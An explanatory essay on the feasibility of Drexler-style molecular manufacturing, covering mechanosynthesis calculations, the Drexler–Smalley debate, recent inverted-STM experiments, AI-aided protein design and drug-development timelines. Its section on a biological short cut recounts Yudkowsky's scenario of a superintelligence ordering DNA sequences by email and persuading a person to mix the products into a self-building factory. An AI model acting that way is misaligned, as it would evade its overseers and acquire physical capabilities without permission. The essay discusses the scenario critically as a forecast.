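A layer of hydrogen atoms normally covers diamond and keeps it from reacting. To add carbon, a molecular arm first removes two neighbouring hydrogen atoms with a tool that strongly attracts hydrogen. This leaves two carbon atoms that each have an unused bond. A second tool then adds the new carbon.

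1. The tip of the tool picks up a dimer, a pair of carbon atoms joined to each other. Two oxygen atoms on the tip hold the pair.
2. The arm moves the tip until the dimer is directly over the two unused bonds. The surroundings are a vacuum or an unreactive gas, so the dimer has nothing else to react with on the way.
3. The dimer bonds to the diamond, and its bonds to the oxygen atoms break. The reaction releases much more energy than the random jostling of heat could supply, so it is very unlikely to reverse.
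4. The arm withdraws the tip and leaves the two carbon atoms behind.
5. The factory recharges the tip with a new dimer. It also has to strip the captured hydrogen from the first tool before that tool can work again.

A third tool can insert single carbon atoms, and a fourth puts hydrogen back on the surface to make it unreactive again. These four tools could make only structures of carbon and hydrogen, but those include diamond, which would be enough to make gears, bearings and more arms.

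The arm can also use force. In a reaction that Drexler drew for the magazine *Chemical & Engineering News*, a double bond holds a carbon atom to the tip. The arm pushes the atom into the workpiece, twists by 90 degrees to break half the double bond, and pulls to break the other half. Chemists who mix molecules in a flask cannot grip one and twist it.

### What exploratory engineering can show

Drexler's method, called exploratory engineering, uses known physics to show that a device nobody can yet build could work. An appendix to *Nanosystems* describes the method under the name "theoretical applied science". An exploratory engineer chooses a design that is easy to analyse, even if it is far from optimal, whereas an ordinary engineer looks for the best product that a factory can make now. The exploratory engineer then allows for unknowns by making pessimistic assumptions. For example, Drexler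 assumed a billion atoms for a device that he thought needed 150 million.

Drexler's designs use diamond and similar materials because they are stiff and regular, which makes the calculations much easier than for a floppy protein in water. He told Open Philanthropy that soft machines made of proteins are difficult to design but fairly simple to make, while hard machines are simple to design but so far impossible to make.

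If the analysis is right, some machine of this kind could exist and perform at least this well. The analysis cannot show how to build the machine, when anyone will do so or what it will cost. The conclusion also depends on every essential part working. If a machine needs ten parts and each has an independent 90% chance of working as calculated, the whole machine has about a 35% chance. Safety margins help when an estimate is somewhat wrong, but they may not help when the designer has left out an effect.

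### How far heat moves the tip

The best-known calculation in the debate concerns heat, which makes every part of a machine vibrate. Quantum mechanics also makes the parts' positions uncertain, but according to AccessScience, thermal vibration matters far more for parts of this size at room temperature.

The simplest estimate treats the arm as a spring that pulls its tip back towards the target. The spring's stiffness, k_s, is the force needed to move the tip a given distance. At temperature T, heat gives the spring an average energy of ½kT, where k is Boltzmann's constant, and a spring stretched by a distance x stores an energy of ½k_s·x². Setting the two equal gives the formula that appears in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, a book on medical uses of such machines:

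σ² = kT / k_s

Here σ is the typical distance between the tip and its target. At 300 K, about the temperature of a warm room, kT is 4.14 × 10^-21 joules. If the stiffness is 10 newtons per metre, σ² is 4.14 × 10^-22 square metres, and σ is about 0.02 nanometres. Neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond are 0.154 nanometres apart, so the typical error is about an eighth of a bond length, which is too small for heat to make a stiff arm constantly miss its atom.

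But the arm has to hit its target nearly every time. Suppose a reaction fails whenever the tip is off by more than half a bond length along one axis. That distance is 3.8σ, so the arm would miss about once in 6,500 tries. An arm with a stiffness of about 26 newtons per metre would miss once in a billion tries. Cooling the original arm with liquid nitrogen would halve σ and make misses even rarer than that.

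The formula also leaves out the workpiece and everything that connects it to the arm, which can bend too. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* warns designers to consider the whole loop from tool tip to workpiece. Two springs of 10 newtons per metre, joined end to end, are half as stiff as one. The typical error then rises to 0.029 nanometres, and the tip misses by half a bond length about once in 130 tries. Even a perfectly placed molecule may react in the wrong way, which the formula doesn't account for.

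### The argument with Smalley

The chemist Richard Smalley shared a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon atoms. He said that Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* had started his interest in nanotechnology. By 2001 he was Drexler's most prominent critic, partly because he feared that stories of self-copying robots would turn the public against the field.

Smalley made two objections in *Scientific American* that year. He argued that controlling a chemical reaction means controlling ten or so atoms at once, each with its own "finger", and that there is no room for that many fingers because they are also made of atoms. He called this the fat fingers problem. His second objection, the sticky fingers problem, was that an atom would bond to the finger carrying it and would not come off.

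Smalley and Drexler argued about this in four letters, published in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). Drexler replied that his machines have no such fingers. They position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms are already bonded together. To keep a piece from sticking to the tip, the designer can choose one that bonds more strongly to the workpiece, as the carbon dimer does.

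This is a good answer, although Drexler was unfair to call Smalley's "fingers" objection a straw man. He wrote that he had always proposed positioning molecules rather than individual atoms, but the passage in *Engines of Creation* describes an arm that can add material atom by atom, so Smalley had some reason to read it as he did.

Smalley then responded to Drexler's remark that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry without fingers. If an assembler uses something like an enzyme, he wrote, it must work in water, and it can't make anything that water would spoil. Living things don't make steel, copper or crystals of silicon. Drexler answered that his factories contain no enzymes. Machinery, instead of a liquid, would bring molecules together, and it would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping other molecules apart.

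Smalley overstated his case about water. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) notes that one of the protein complexes in photosynthesis does not operate in water. Manufacturers also grow diamond from a gas, without enzymes. But that process relies on enormous numbers of random collisions, so it doesn't show that a machine could choose where each carbon atom goes.

In his last letter, Smalley made the stronger argument that pushing two molecules together will usually produce some reaction, but mostly not the desired one. For the desired reaction, the atoms have to move along a particular path, and a robot arm controls only a few of the ways they can move. He had seen no convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

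That may be true, but a short list could be enough. The four tools described above would make a wide range of diamond parts if their reactions worked. Smalley's point is a much stronger objection to Drexler's claim, in the same exchange, that mechanosynthesis would lead to chemically diverse products of almost every kind.

Philip Moriarty, a physicist who later won funding for experiments on mechanosynthesis, holds a similar view. In IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*, he credits Drexler with a "careful and clever choice" of system in *Nanosystems*, but says he has never understood why people think the method extends to practically every element. He thinks Smalley made some important criticisms but misunderstood key aspects of the proposal.

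### Jones's objections to the moving parts

Many sceptics thought Smalley had settled the matter. The physicist Richard Jones, also a sceptic, disagreed. He reported on his blog, Soft Machines, that a friend had asked her nanotechnology students at the University of Pennsylvania to judge the debate, and that an overwhelming majority had favoured Drexler. Jones thought sceptics needed better arguments, and in *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, also on the blog, he offered some against the machinery in Drexler's 1992 book.

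**Surfaces can rearrange themselves.** Designers draw gears and bearings with modelling software that assumes a part will be stable if its bonds are complete and not too distorted. But small parts are mostly surface, and surface atoms often move into a different pattern, which physicists call reconstruction. Some tiny diamonds, for example, have a coating like graphite. A part might still keep its intended shape for long enough to be useful, but checking this would require calculating how much energy it takes to rearrange the part. Freitas and Merkle (2008), in *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*, reply that most diamond particles of this size don't turn to graphite if a suitable layer, such as hydrogen, covers the surface. This reply addresses the diamond example better than the general objection, because gears have odder shapes and more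 strained bonds than simple particles.

**Heat makes the parts fit badly.** Jones accepts Drexler's method for calculating thermal motion but objects that Drexler applied it to an arm, which has no interlocking parts and is much simpler than an engine. Jones's university workshop can easily make a one-inch part to within a ten-thousandth of an inch. The same relative precision in a 10-nanometre part would allow an error of only 0.001 nanometres, a twentieth of the typical error calculated above.

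One of Drexler's defenders replied in the comments that such precision was unnecessary, because molecular parts can flex without wearing out. He pointed to a calculation in *Nanosystems* in which the gap in a bearing could vary by 0.06 nanometres with very little resistance to turning. Jones answered that a tight fit presses the surfaces together hard enough to cause substantial friction, and neither had a simulation of a complete machine to settle the disagreement.

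**Friction may be much higher than Drexler estimated.** Small machines have a lot of surface for their volume, and the parts of ordinary machinery often stick together when engineers shrink it. Perfectly smooth diamond surfaces should slide much more easily, and Freitas and Merkle note that experiments have demonstrated extremely low friction between surfaces whose atoms don't line up. But Drexler's friction estimates were much too low in the cases where Jones could compare them with detailed simulations.

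Even a small energy loss could matter because the machines would be so powerful. Rintamaki lists claims that electric motors could handle more than 10^15 watts per cubic metre, or a billion watts per cubic centimetre, and that a cooling system could remove about 100,000 watts from a one-cubic-centimetre machine. Motors that filled that volume and ran at full power would produce too much heat for it to remove if they wasted more than one part in 10,000 of their energy. A sensible designer would use far fewer motors or run them at lower power, but would give up some of the promised performance.

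Jones adds that Drexler described the motor only in outline. The motor moves electric charge across tiny gaps, and thermal motion could disturb the current because it depends so strongly on the width of each gap. The surfaces of the materials would also have to stay intact.

**Stray molecules could damage the machinery.** Water or oxygen that reached an exposed reactive surface would probably react with it. The factory therefore has to take in raw material and deliver products without letting anything else through. Cells have pumps that select particular molecules, but Jones points out that these pumps are flexible and make mistakes, which a cell can tolerate.

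The design in *Nanosystems* includes several sorting stages in a row. If each stage let through one unwanted molecule in 1,000, five stages would let through one in 10^15. This calculation assumes that the stages fail independently and that nothing leaks around them. Jones wants to see a rigid valve or pump designed in atomic detail. Freitas and Merkle say that working parts would stay inside sealed housings, but the housings don't solve the problem of the inlets.

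Jones's last challenge is to find a way from existing technology to the finished factory. Drexler would begin with protein-like machines in water and gradually replace them with harder and drier ones. Jones considers these two kinds of engineering incompatible and doesn't see how anyone could get from one to the other.

Freitas and Merkle call the problems "research challenges, not showstoppers", and say that nobody has done intense research on diamond machinery. Both statements may be right, but neither is evidence that the machines would work. Freitas and Merkle belong to the Nanofactory Collaboration, which has kept its own list of unsolved technical problems since 2001 and has added those raised by Jones and Moriarty.

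### The 2006 review

Drexler asked for an independent scientific review in both of his 2003 letters. That same week, an American law called for a study of whether molecular self-assembly was feasible for manufacturing. In self-assembly, drifting molecules join up by themselves, which is much less than Drexler proposed. The National Research Council committee that did the study decided to consider his factories as well.

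The committee found that his arguments used accepted scientific knowledge, and it did not call the factories impossible. To make large objects, the factories would need very few errors, very high speed and almost perfect energy efficiency. The committee concluded that these figures could be calculated in theory, but that nobody could reliably predict what a real system would achieve. Calculating that a structure would be stable also doesn't show how to make it.

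The committee compared the work with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of space travel by rocket and with current studies of space elevators. The first satellite reached orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's study, and nobody has built a space elevator. Exploratory engineering can therefore be right long before anyone can act on it, but the comparison with rockets doesn't show that Drexler's factories can be built. The committee recommended funding experiments that could test the theory.

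### Which design each objection affects

| Objection | Assembler of 1986 | Factory of 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Fat and sticky fingers | Applies only if the arm handles single atoms | Mostly misses, because the tools carry molecules chosen to let go |
| Enzymes need water | Misses | Misses |
| Few reactions work reliably | Serious, because it was meant to build so many things | Weak for diamond parts, strong for most other products |
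| Stray molecules | Severe, because it floats in a bottle of chemicals | Serious at the inlets and outlets |
| Surface changes, friction and thermal motion | Serious | Serious for complex moving parts |
| Copies could spread out of control | Applies | Mostly misses, although factories could build more factories |
| Nobody knows how to build it | Applies | Applies |

None of these objections identifies a physical law that forbids the factory. According to Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use*, Jones himself regards rigid diamond machines as at least theoretically feasible, but not as a practical route to advanced nanotechnology. The weakness is in the design, because *Nanosystems* analyses many components but only sketches several essential ones. Calculations for a stiff arm reasonably support the claim that a machine could put some molecules where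 intended, but they give much less support for a whole factory, whose motors, bearings and valves must all work together for years.

Simulations could narrow that gap, within the limits of all such calculations, and experiments could narrow it further. In the comments under his six challenges, Jones imagined refereeing a $50 million proposal to develop molecular manufacturing. He wrote that he would reject it but offer $2 million for preliminary studies of his objections and invite the applicants to come back in two years.

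## Molecular manufacturing: laboratory progress and what AI could add

While people argued about Drexler's factory, experimenters were learning to move atoms one at a time. Their main instrument is the scanning tunnelling microscope, which holds a sharp tip about a nanometre from a surface. A voltage drives a tiny current across the gap, and the current changes so steeply with distance that it can reveal single atoms. The tip can also push, pull or pick up those atoms.

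### Moving, removing and replacing atoms

In 1990 Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer reported that they had slid 35 xenon atoms across a nickel surface to spell IBM, their employer's name. Xenon hardly reacts with anything, so the experiment made none of the strong chemical bonds that building a solid object requires in great numbers.

In 2003, Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues in Japan broke and made bonds between silicon atoms by mechanical force alone. They gently pressed the tip of an atomic force microscope, which senses the force on its tip, into a silicon surface until one chosen atom came loose, leaving its neighbours in place. They also put a silicon atom back into a hole left this way. In 2008, Yoshiaki Sugimoto and colleagues swapped atoms on the tip with atoms in the surface to spell "Si" with 12 silicon atoms. This took about an hour and a half at room temperature.

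Other groups have worked with silicon coated in hydrogen, which makes its surface unreactive. Electrons from a tip can knock off chosen hydrogen atoms and leave reactive gaps, and molecules of a suitable gas then stick only in those gaps. Engineers have used this to put phosphorus atoms into silicon almost exactly where they want them, and have made transistors that work with a single phosphorus atom. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* that the gas molecules still land at random angles. Precise placement has also worked for only a few elements. Some mistakes can be reversed, as Taleana Huff and colleagues showed in 2017 when they used a tip to press single hydrogen atoms back into the gaps.

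### Diamond in theory, silicon in practice

Drexler wanted to build with diamond, and Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle worked out in detail how that might be done. In 2008 they proposed a set of nine molecular tools that could build diamond, recharge one another and make more tools, starting from four simple chemicals. Their calculations covered 328 reaction steps and 354 ways a step might go wrong.

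All of this work was done on a computer, and such calculations can conflict. In an early simulation by Freitas, Merkle and colleagues, a germanium tool for placing pairs of carbon atoms on diamond failed four times out of five, and a silicon version failed every time. In a later, more detailed simulation, the germanium tool succeeded every time.

One experimental group, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, joined their Nanofactory Collaboration. Starting in 2008, it spent ten months on diamond and got only a few blurred images. An experimenter who damages a tip while working on silicon can press it into the surface and pick up fresh silicon. Diamond is too hard for that, so the experimenter has to move the tip to a metal sample for repair and then back. Clean, flat diamond surfaces are also harder to prepare. The group gave up on diamond and moved to silicon, where it used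 a tip to flip surface atoms back and forth.

### The inverted microscope

The most important recent results come from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa. It began as Nanofactory Corporation, which the Canadian Bank Note Company bought in 2017, according to *Frontiers of Longevity Science* on Somewhereville, the blog of company scientist Damian Allis. Freitas and Merkle are co-authors on its papers. For years the group filed patents instead of publishing, and its first experimental paper appeared in August 2025, according to Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025).

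An ordinary probe tip makes a poor chemical tool because nobody knows exactly which atoms are at its end, and one touch can rearrange them. Barrera and colleagues avoided this problem by swapping the roles of tip and surface. Their moving probe is a silicon pyramid with a clean, flat top tens of nanometres across, where the building takes place. Copies of a single molecule are scattered on the surface below. Each is a rigid cage on three legs, with a pair of carbon atoms pointing upwards, and acts as a sharp tip that maps the flat probe above it. When one copy is used up, the probe moves to another, which can be used to image the same spot and carry out the next step.

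The company's first test with this microscope was to remove single hydrogen atoms from the probe. An iodine atom caps each molecule and keeps it from reacting too early. The experimenters removed the cap with a voltage, lined the molecule up with one hydrogen atom, and set the voltage to zero so that only movement could cause a reaction. Then they brought the two surfaces together in small steps.

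The researchers calculated that the hydrogen atom releases about 2 electronvolts when it moves to the molecule, but at larger distances it first has to cross a barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts. The experiment ran at 4.4 degrees above absolute zero, where the typical thermal energy is about 3,000 times smaller than the barrier. Moving the surfaces closer lowers the barrier until it disappears and the atom transfers. The transfer worked in 27 of 28 trials.

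### Placing carbon

In May 2026 the company reported in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) that it could also add atoms. The team first stripped two hydrogen atoms from the probe to make a reactive site. They then brought an uncapped molecule up to the site in steps of 50 picometres (0.05 nanometres), taking an image after each step. Eventually the molecule's carbon pair bonded to the probe's silicon. When the probe pulled away, the bond between the carbon and the molecule's germanium atom broke, and the pair stayed on the probe.

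The researchers placed nine pairs of carbon atoms in the shape of an X. They also put one pair on top of another, making a four-carbon chain that nobody had reported before. To measure reliability, they repeated each step needed to make two such chains side by side.

| Step | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Place the first pair | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
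| Lengthen one pair to four atoms | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Lengthen the other | 27 of 32 | 84% |

At these rates, a run of all four steps would succeed about 70% of the time and produce a structure of eight carbon atoms. A run of 100 steps, each with a 93% success rate, would succeed about once in 1,400 tries. A billion-atom device needs an error rate of about one in a billion steps if errors cannot be repaired, so the error rate would have to fall by a factor of tens of millions.

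Repair makes the requirement much less strict. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which a step left a stray silicon atom on the surface and another molecule then removed it. An operator can use the microscope to check for mistakes after every step and can sometimes undo them. Each repair takes time, though, and some unwanted products may bond too firmly to remove.

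Blue and colleagues also found that results depend heavily on the tool and surface. On silicon without a hydrogen coat, the original molecule left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 tries. In many of the others, it pulled out a silicon atom instead. The team then replaced the molecule's germanium atom with carbon, which grips the pair more tightly, and shortened the legs. The new molecule pulled out a silicon atom in all 63 tries at 4 degrees above absolute zero and all 100 at 77 degrees, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. Even with no failures in 163 tries, the true failure rate could be about 2%. The team used the new molecule to remove about ten atoms in sequence.

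According to Future Timeline's *Atom-by-atom manufacturing takes a step forward* (2026), Allis wrote that the controversy over feasibility "may have found its end". He has a good case on one part of it, because Smalley had said that a reactive fragment would stick to the tool carrying it, and here more than 90% of the fragments detached. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* draws the same conclusion, but it comes from a cryonics newsletter whose readers hope that molecular machines will one day repair frozen bodies.

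The experiments don't address Jones's objections, which are about bearings, motors and valves. Each molecule works only once, but a factory would have to recharge its tools. The results come from the company's own laboratory, and Future Timeline noted in June that the carbon paper had not yet been peer-reviewed.

### From 18 atoms to a gram

A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms. At the speed of the 2008 experiment, eight atoms an hour, one tip would need about 700 million billion years to place that many, or 50 million times the age of the universe. CBN's procedure is unlikely to be much faster, since it requires a new image after every small movement. If a future version placed a pair of atoms every second without a mistake, one tip would still need about 800 trillion years, and finishing in one year would require about 800 trillion tips working in parallel.

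Drexler's targets, as listed in Open Philanthropy's review, are for each device to perform more than a million operations a second and for the devices together to build a one-kilogram object in under three hours. Even if every operation added two atoms, about 2.5 quadrillion devices would have to work at once. That is too many to make with a microscope, so the plan depends on devices that build other devices. CBN's work is still many steps away from the first such device.

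Living things already build at this scale. A bacterium that divides every 20 minutes adds about six million carbon atoms a second to its copy. Bacteria do this in warm water, without a vacuum chamber, and trillions of them can work at the same time, so some people would rather start from biology.

### Building with DNA and proteins

In 2006 Paul Rothemund showed how to fold DNA into chosen shapes, a technique called DNA origami. He mixed one long strand of about 7,000 DNA letters with more than 200 short strands, each designed to stick to two or more separate parts of the long one and pull them together. When the mixture cooled, the strands folded into squares, stars and smiling faces about 100 nanometres across. One small drop could produce about 50 billion copies of a shape in a few hours. About 10% to 90% of the copies were well formed, depending on the shape.

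DNA folding positions billions of times more atoms per second than any microscope can. But it only arranges strands that chemists or bacteria have already made, and it places features about 6 nanometres apart, roughly the length of 40 carbon bonds. DNA is good scaffolding for other molecules, but it is too soft to be a good substitute for diamond in parts such as gears.

Proteins allow finer control. A bacterial ribosome joins up to about 20 amino acids a second, with perhaps one mistake in 10,000, and the chain then folds into a particular shape. In 2003 David Baker's group made a protein with a shape unlike any known in nature, and its structure matched the design to within about a tenth of a nanometre. In 2008 the group reported designed enzymes that speed up simple reactions, and in 2022 it reported designed proteins that assemble into an axle inside a ring. The ring can turn, but only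 at random, because heat jostles it and nothing drives it in one direction.

AI has helped more with protein design than with any other part of the work toward molecular machines. With older design programs, experts had to try hundreds or thousands of candidates for each one that worked. In tests published in 2023, about one in five designs from RFdiffusion, a specialised system from Baker's group, bound to its intended target. But a protein that binds to another molecule is much simpler than a machine that performs a series of steps. To design a machine, researchers have to control how the parts move as well as the shape they settle into, and models have far fewer measurements of movement than of shape to learn from.

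### What AI could speed up

Part of the microscope work takes skill, which AI systems have started to learn. In 2020 Philipp Leinen and colleagues trained a program by trial and error to peel single molecules off a silver surface with a microscope tip. The molecule came off the tip if the program pulled along the wrong path, but the program found working paths without human demonstrations. Two years later a group in Finland used a similar method to push silver atoms into a planned pattern. Neither program built a new solid, but a program could take over many steps of CBN's procedure, such as choosing a well-placed molecule, lining it up, and judging from the next image whether the reaction went as planned.

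A program of this kind could run many microscopes day and night. It would remove the time operators spend looking and deciding, but not the time the microscopes take to scan. A laboratory with a thousand such instruments could test new tools and reactions very quickly, but it would still produce too little material to see.

AI might help more with designing tools. Replacing germanium with carbon changed the outcome completely, and chemists could try many other cages, legs and fragments. They must make each new molecule, often in many stages, so a program that picked the ten most promising out of a million would save years of work.

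CBN's own results show how hard it is to predict by calculation which side will keep the carbon pair. When the probe pulls away, the pair stays with whichever side holds it more tightly. Cowie and colleagues calculated 5.200 electronvolts for the bond to the tool and 5.139 for the bond to the silicon, which slightly favours the tool, but on the prepared surface the carbon nearly always stayed on the silicon. Blue and colleagues calculated 5.213 and 5.184 for the same bonds, so the two papers' values differ by about as much as the gap between the two bonds.

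More accurate calculations could probably settle a case like this one, because they are feasible when only a few dozen atoms matter. But a whole bearing or motor has thousands of atoms. Errors would build up over many reactions, and someone would have to make the design to check it.

### The claim that biology offers a short cut

Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence could do all this very quickly. In 2022 he described how it might design a set of proteins, email the DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, and persuade someone to mix the products in a beaker. The proteins would assemble themselves into a crude factory, which would build more advanced machines from a diamond-like material. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares cite living cells as evidence that tiny self-copying factories are possible.

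Some of what is claimed for AI in molecular manufacturing is realistic. Companies make DNA and proteins to order, and AlphaFold has accurately predicted protein shapes, a task some people had thought would need impossibly large computers. A system much better than RFdiffusion, an AI model that designs proteins, might design working protein machines in far fewer attempts than people need.

The protein factory would have trouble building anything harder than protein. Cells are soft machines that can copy themselves in water, but no known cell builds diamond. An arm a hundred times softer than the stiff one in the earlier calculation would stray ten times as far from its target, farther than the length of a carbon bond. The exposed carbon on CBN's tools would also react with water almost at once. A designer would need a series of intermediate machines, each able to build a slightly stiffer or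 drier one, and nobody has described such a series in detail.

Yudkowsky has since come to prefer the term "covalently bonded" to "diamond" for these machines, which would be held together by strong bonds where proteins rely on weak ones. This makes the claim easier to defend, because a designer could choose from an enormous number of materials. But every bacterium contains covalent bonds, so the phrase barely narrows down what the machine would be. Weak bonds are also useful because they let a cell take its parts apart and reassemble them, which is difficult if everything sticks permanently.

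People who expect AI to provide a shortcut reply that the present pace of research is a poor guide. They argue that someone in 1600 who knew only the craftsmen of the day would have thought a flying machine impossible. In their view, a million AI systems, each better than the best chemist, could explore far more designs in a year than a few small groups have in forty years. Human technicians could carry out their experiments at first, and the systems might build automated laboratories within a year or two.

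Sceptics answer that technicians work at human speed, that robotic laboratories take people and time to build, and that new technologies usually have unforeseen faults. For example, after years of calculations about the tools, Moriarty's group learned how difficult diamond was to work with by trying it.

The two sides disagree mainly about how many rounds of experiment the work would need. The beaker scenario allows for almost none, because every stage has to work the first time from calculation alone. Success is much more plausible for a superintelligence with cooperative laboratories and several years to test each stage and fix the failures. It might well build something between a cell and Drexler's factory.

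### Why the assemblers did not arrive

In 1986 Drexler expected assemblers within about 30 years. Others expected them sooner, and in 1999 Yudkowsky guessed they would arrive by 2010. The Nanofactory Collaboration planned to run programmable assembly in parallel by 2023 and to have commercial factories by 2030. In 2026 CBN reported the first step of such a plan, on silicon instead of diamond.

Open Philanthropy asked Drexler and four other specialists about this for a review from about 2015. Jones thought progress had been slow mainly because the science is hard. Drexler blamed a lack of agreement about whether the factories were feasible and how to develop them, which left nobody willing to start. The American government's nanotechnology programme had a budget of more than $1.5 billion in 2015, but none of it went to a focused effort on atomically precise manufacturing. Jones estimated that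 about $150 million over ten years would make the field grow significantly.

A third explanation is that the steps toward an assembler produced little to sell. Chip makers could pay for each improvement with the profits from the last one. An investor in molecular manufacturing might wait 10 or 20 years for the first assembler, whose main use would be to build better assemblers, perhaps for a competitor. A US government like the one that ran the Manhattan Project and the Moon landings might have paid anyway, but it had no comparable reason to.

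CBN's history partly tests these explanations. The company had a patient owner, and Cowie and colleagues also acknowledge money from the Canadian government. With that support, it did what a small collaboration of theorists could not, so money and organisation clearly mattered. But it still took nine years from the purchase to the first 18 carbon atoms, on an easier material than the one in Drexler's design, which supports Jones too. The lack of intermediate products is still a problem, although the company hopes its methods will be useful for quantum devices and molecular electronics long before anyone builds a factory.

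The review found no scientific consensus on whether atomically precise manufacturing is feasible, and no generally accepted proof or refutation. Most of the five specialists thought some form of it was possible in principle, but they disagreed about how to achieve it. Drexler and Jones preferred to start with soft materials such as DNA and protein, although Jones doubted that these could lead to hard machinery. Moriarty was more enthusiastic about using microscopes, and CBN's results since then have strengthened his case.

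Drexler and Chris Phoenix, another advocate, said that a form of molecular manufacturing able to change society might take less than a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on a route. Neither condition has been met on the scale they had in mind, so the decade that has passed doesn't refute their estimate. The other three expected it to take longer. All five thought that a sudden leap was very unlikely to surprise anyone who followed the field closely, unless a government ran a secret project. Anyone following CBN's work that closely would have had to read its patents.

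## Curing disease and extending life

Unlike forecasts about molecular manufacturing, forecasts about medicine can start from measured development times and success rates, because companies already develop, test and sell medicines on a large scale. Amodei forecasts 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century".

### Amodei's argument

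The forecast rests on the idea that a few new research tools drive most progress in biology, and that more talent would produce them at least ten times as often. Amodei expects the rest of medicine mostly to follow from these tools. He points out that many successful projects had few resources or began as afterthoughts, which suggests to him that ingenuity matters more than money. Others were delayed for years because the scientific community did not support them, as with the work behind mRNA vaccines.

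The mRNA example also fits a less hopeful explanation. Katalin Karikó, who did much of that work, had the idea early but could not get grants for it. If good ideas go untested for lack of funding, a million AI biologists might mostly add to the number of untested ideas.

Amodei stresses that he does not mean a better tool for analysing data. He imagines a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, runs them through robots or human staff, and invents new methods. He expects it to bring more selective gene editing, better control of the immune system and perhaps the ability to regrow tissue. Losey (2024), in *Dario Amodei’s Essay on AI, ‘Machines of Loving Grace’*, sets out the seven predictions that follow:

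- Doctors can prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases. Amodei thinks that fast-evolving hospital bacteria may hold out.
- Most cancer disappears, with deaths and new cases both falling by 95% or more.
- Genetic diseases become preventable and mostly curable.
- Doctors can prevent Alzheimer's disease, although existing damage may be very hard to reverse.
- Treatments improve for most other conditions, such as diabetes and heart disease.
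- People gain "biological freedom", meaning control over things like weight, fertility and appearance.
- The human lifespan doubles to about 150 years.

He also expects that scientists can probably cure most mental illness in the same period.

### From a target to an approved drug

A drug usually works by changing the activity of one kind of molecule in the body, called its target. One target for heart disease is PCSK9, a protein that makes the liver remove less cholesterol from the blood. Geneticists linked it to cholesterol in 2003, and in 2006 they showed that people born with a broken copy of its gene had much less heart disease. Companies then made antibodies that block the protein, tested them in animals and people, and won the first American approval in 2015.

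| Stage | What developers do | Typical time | Share that moves on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Find a molecule whose behaviour affects the disease | Varies from years to decades | No reliable figure |
| Molecule | Find a substance that acts on the target, then improve it | 4.5 years | 51% |
| Animal tests | Check for poisonous effects and choose a starting dose | 1 year | 69% |
| Phase 1 | Test safety and dose in a few dozen people | 2.3 years | 52% |
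| Phase 2 | Look for signs of benefit in up to several hundred patients | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase 3 | Compare with a placebo or existing treatment in hundreds or thousands | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Approval | Submit the evidence to a regulator | 1.3 years | 91% |

The figures for molecules and animal tests come from a 2010 estimate by Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly. The rest come from BIO, the American biotechnology trade association, and cover 2011 to 2020. Altogether, a drug takes about 16 years to go from a known target to approval, 10.5 of them after the first human trial begins.

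Multiplying the last four percentages gives a drug entering phase 1 a 7.9% chance of approval. Phase 2 has the lowest success rate because it is usually the first real test of whether the drug works. *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models* calls it the "killing ground". Between 2006 and 2015, the overall chance of approval was 6.2% for psychiatric drugs, compared with 9.6% for all drugs, which makes the prediction about mental illness look especially ambitious.

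Other estimates differ, partly because analysts disagree about how to count drugs with incomplete records. Wong, Siah and Lo (2018) used data on more than 21,000 compounds in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*. They estimated an overall success rate of 13.8%, with 3.4% for cancer drugs and 33.4% for vaccines against infectious diseases, according to *The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment*.

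Recent figures show no general improvement in clinical development. Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024) reports that the chance of a drug entering phase 1 eventually being approved fell to 6.7% for 2014 to 2023. Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026) reports that clinical development time rose from 8.9 years in 2024 to 10 years in 2025. Finding enough patients for a trial took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9. The wait between one trial and the next also grew by three months, according to IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026).

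### Instant discovery compared with better odds

If AI could instantly produce a finished drug molecule for any known target, it would eliminate the 4.5 years of molecule design and cut the total time from 16 years to 11.5. Approved drugs would reach patients sooner, but each drug's chance of success would stay the same. If companies could afford to put 100 drugs a year into human trials, about eight would still win approval.

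If AI also raised the phase 2 success rate from 29% to 58%, a drug's chance of getting through the trials would double, and the same 100 drugs would produce about 16 approvals.

| | Years from target to approval | Approvals per 100 drugs entering trials | Drugs tested per approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing rates | 16 | 8 | 13 |
| Instant discovery | 11.5 | 8 | 13 |
| Instant discovery and double the success rate | 11.5 | 16 | 6 |

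Instant drug discovery would bring all future drugs forward by 4.5 years, but only once, whereas better odds of approval would double the number of new drugs approved each year. If candidate molecules were free, companies could also get 16 approvals by testing 200 drugs, but they would need twice as many patients and doctors and about twice the money. The industry already spends about $140 billion a year on human trials, according to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*.

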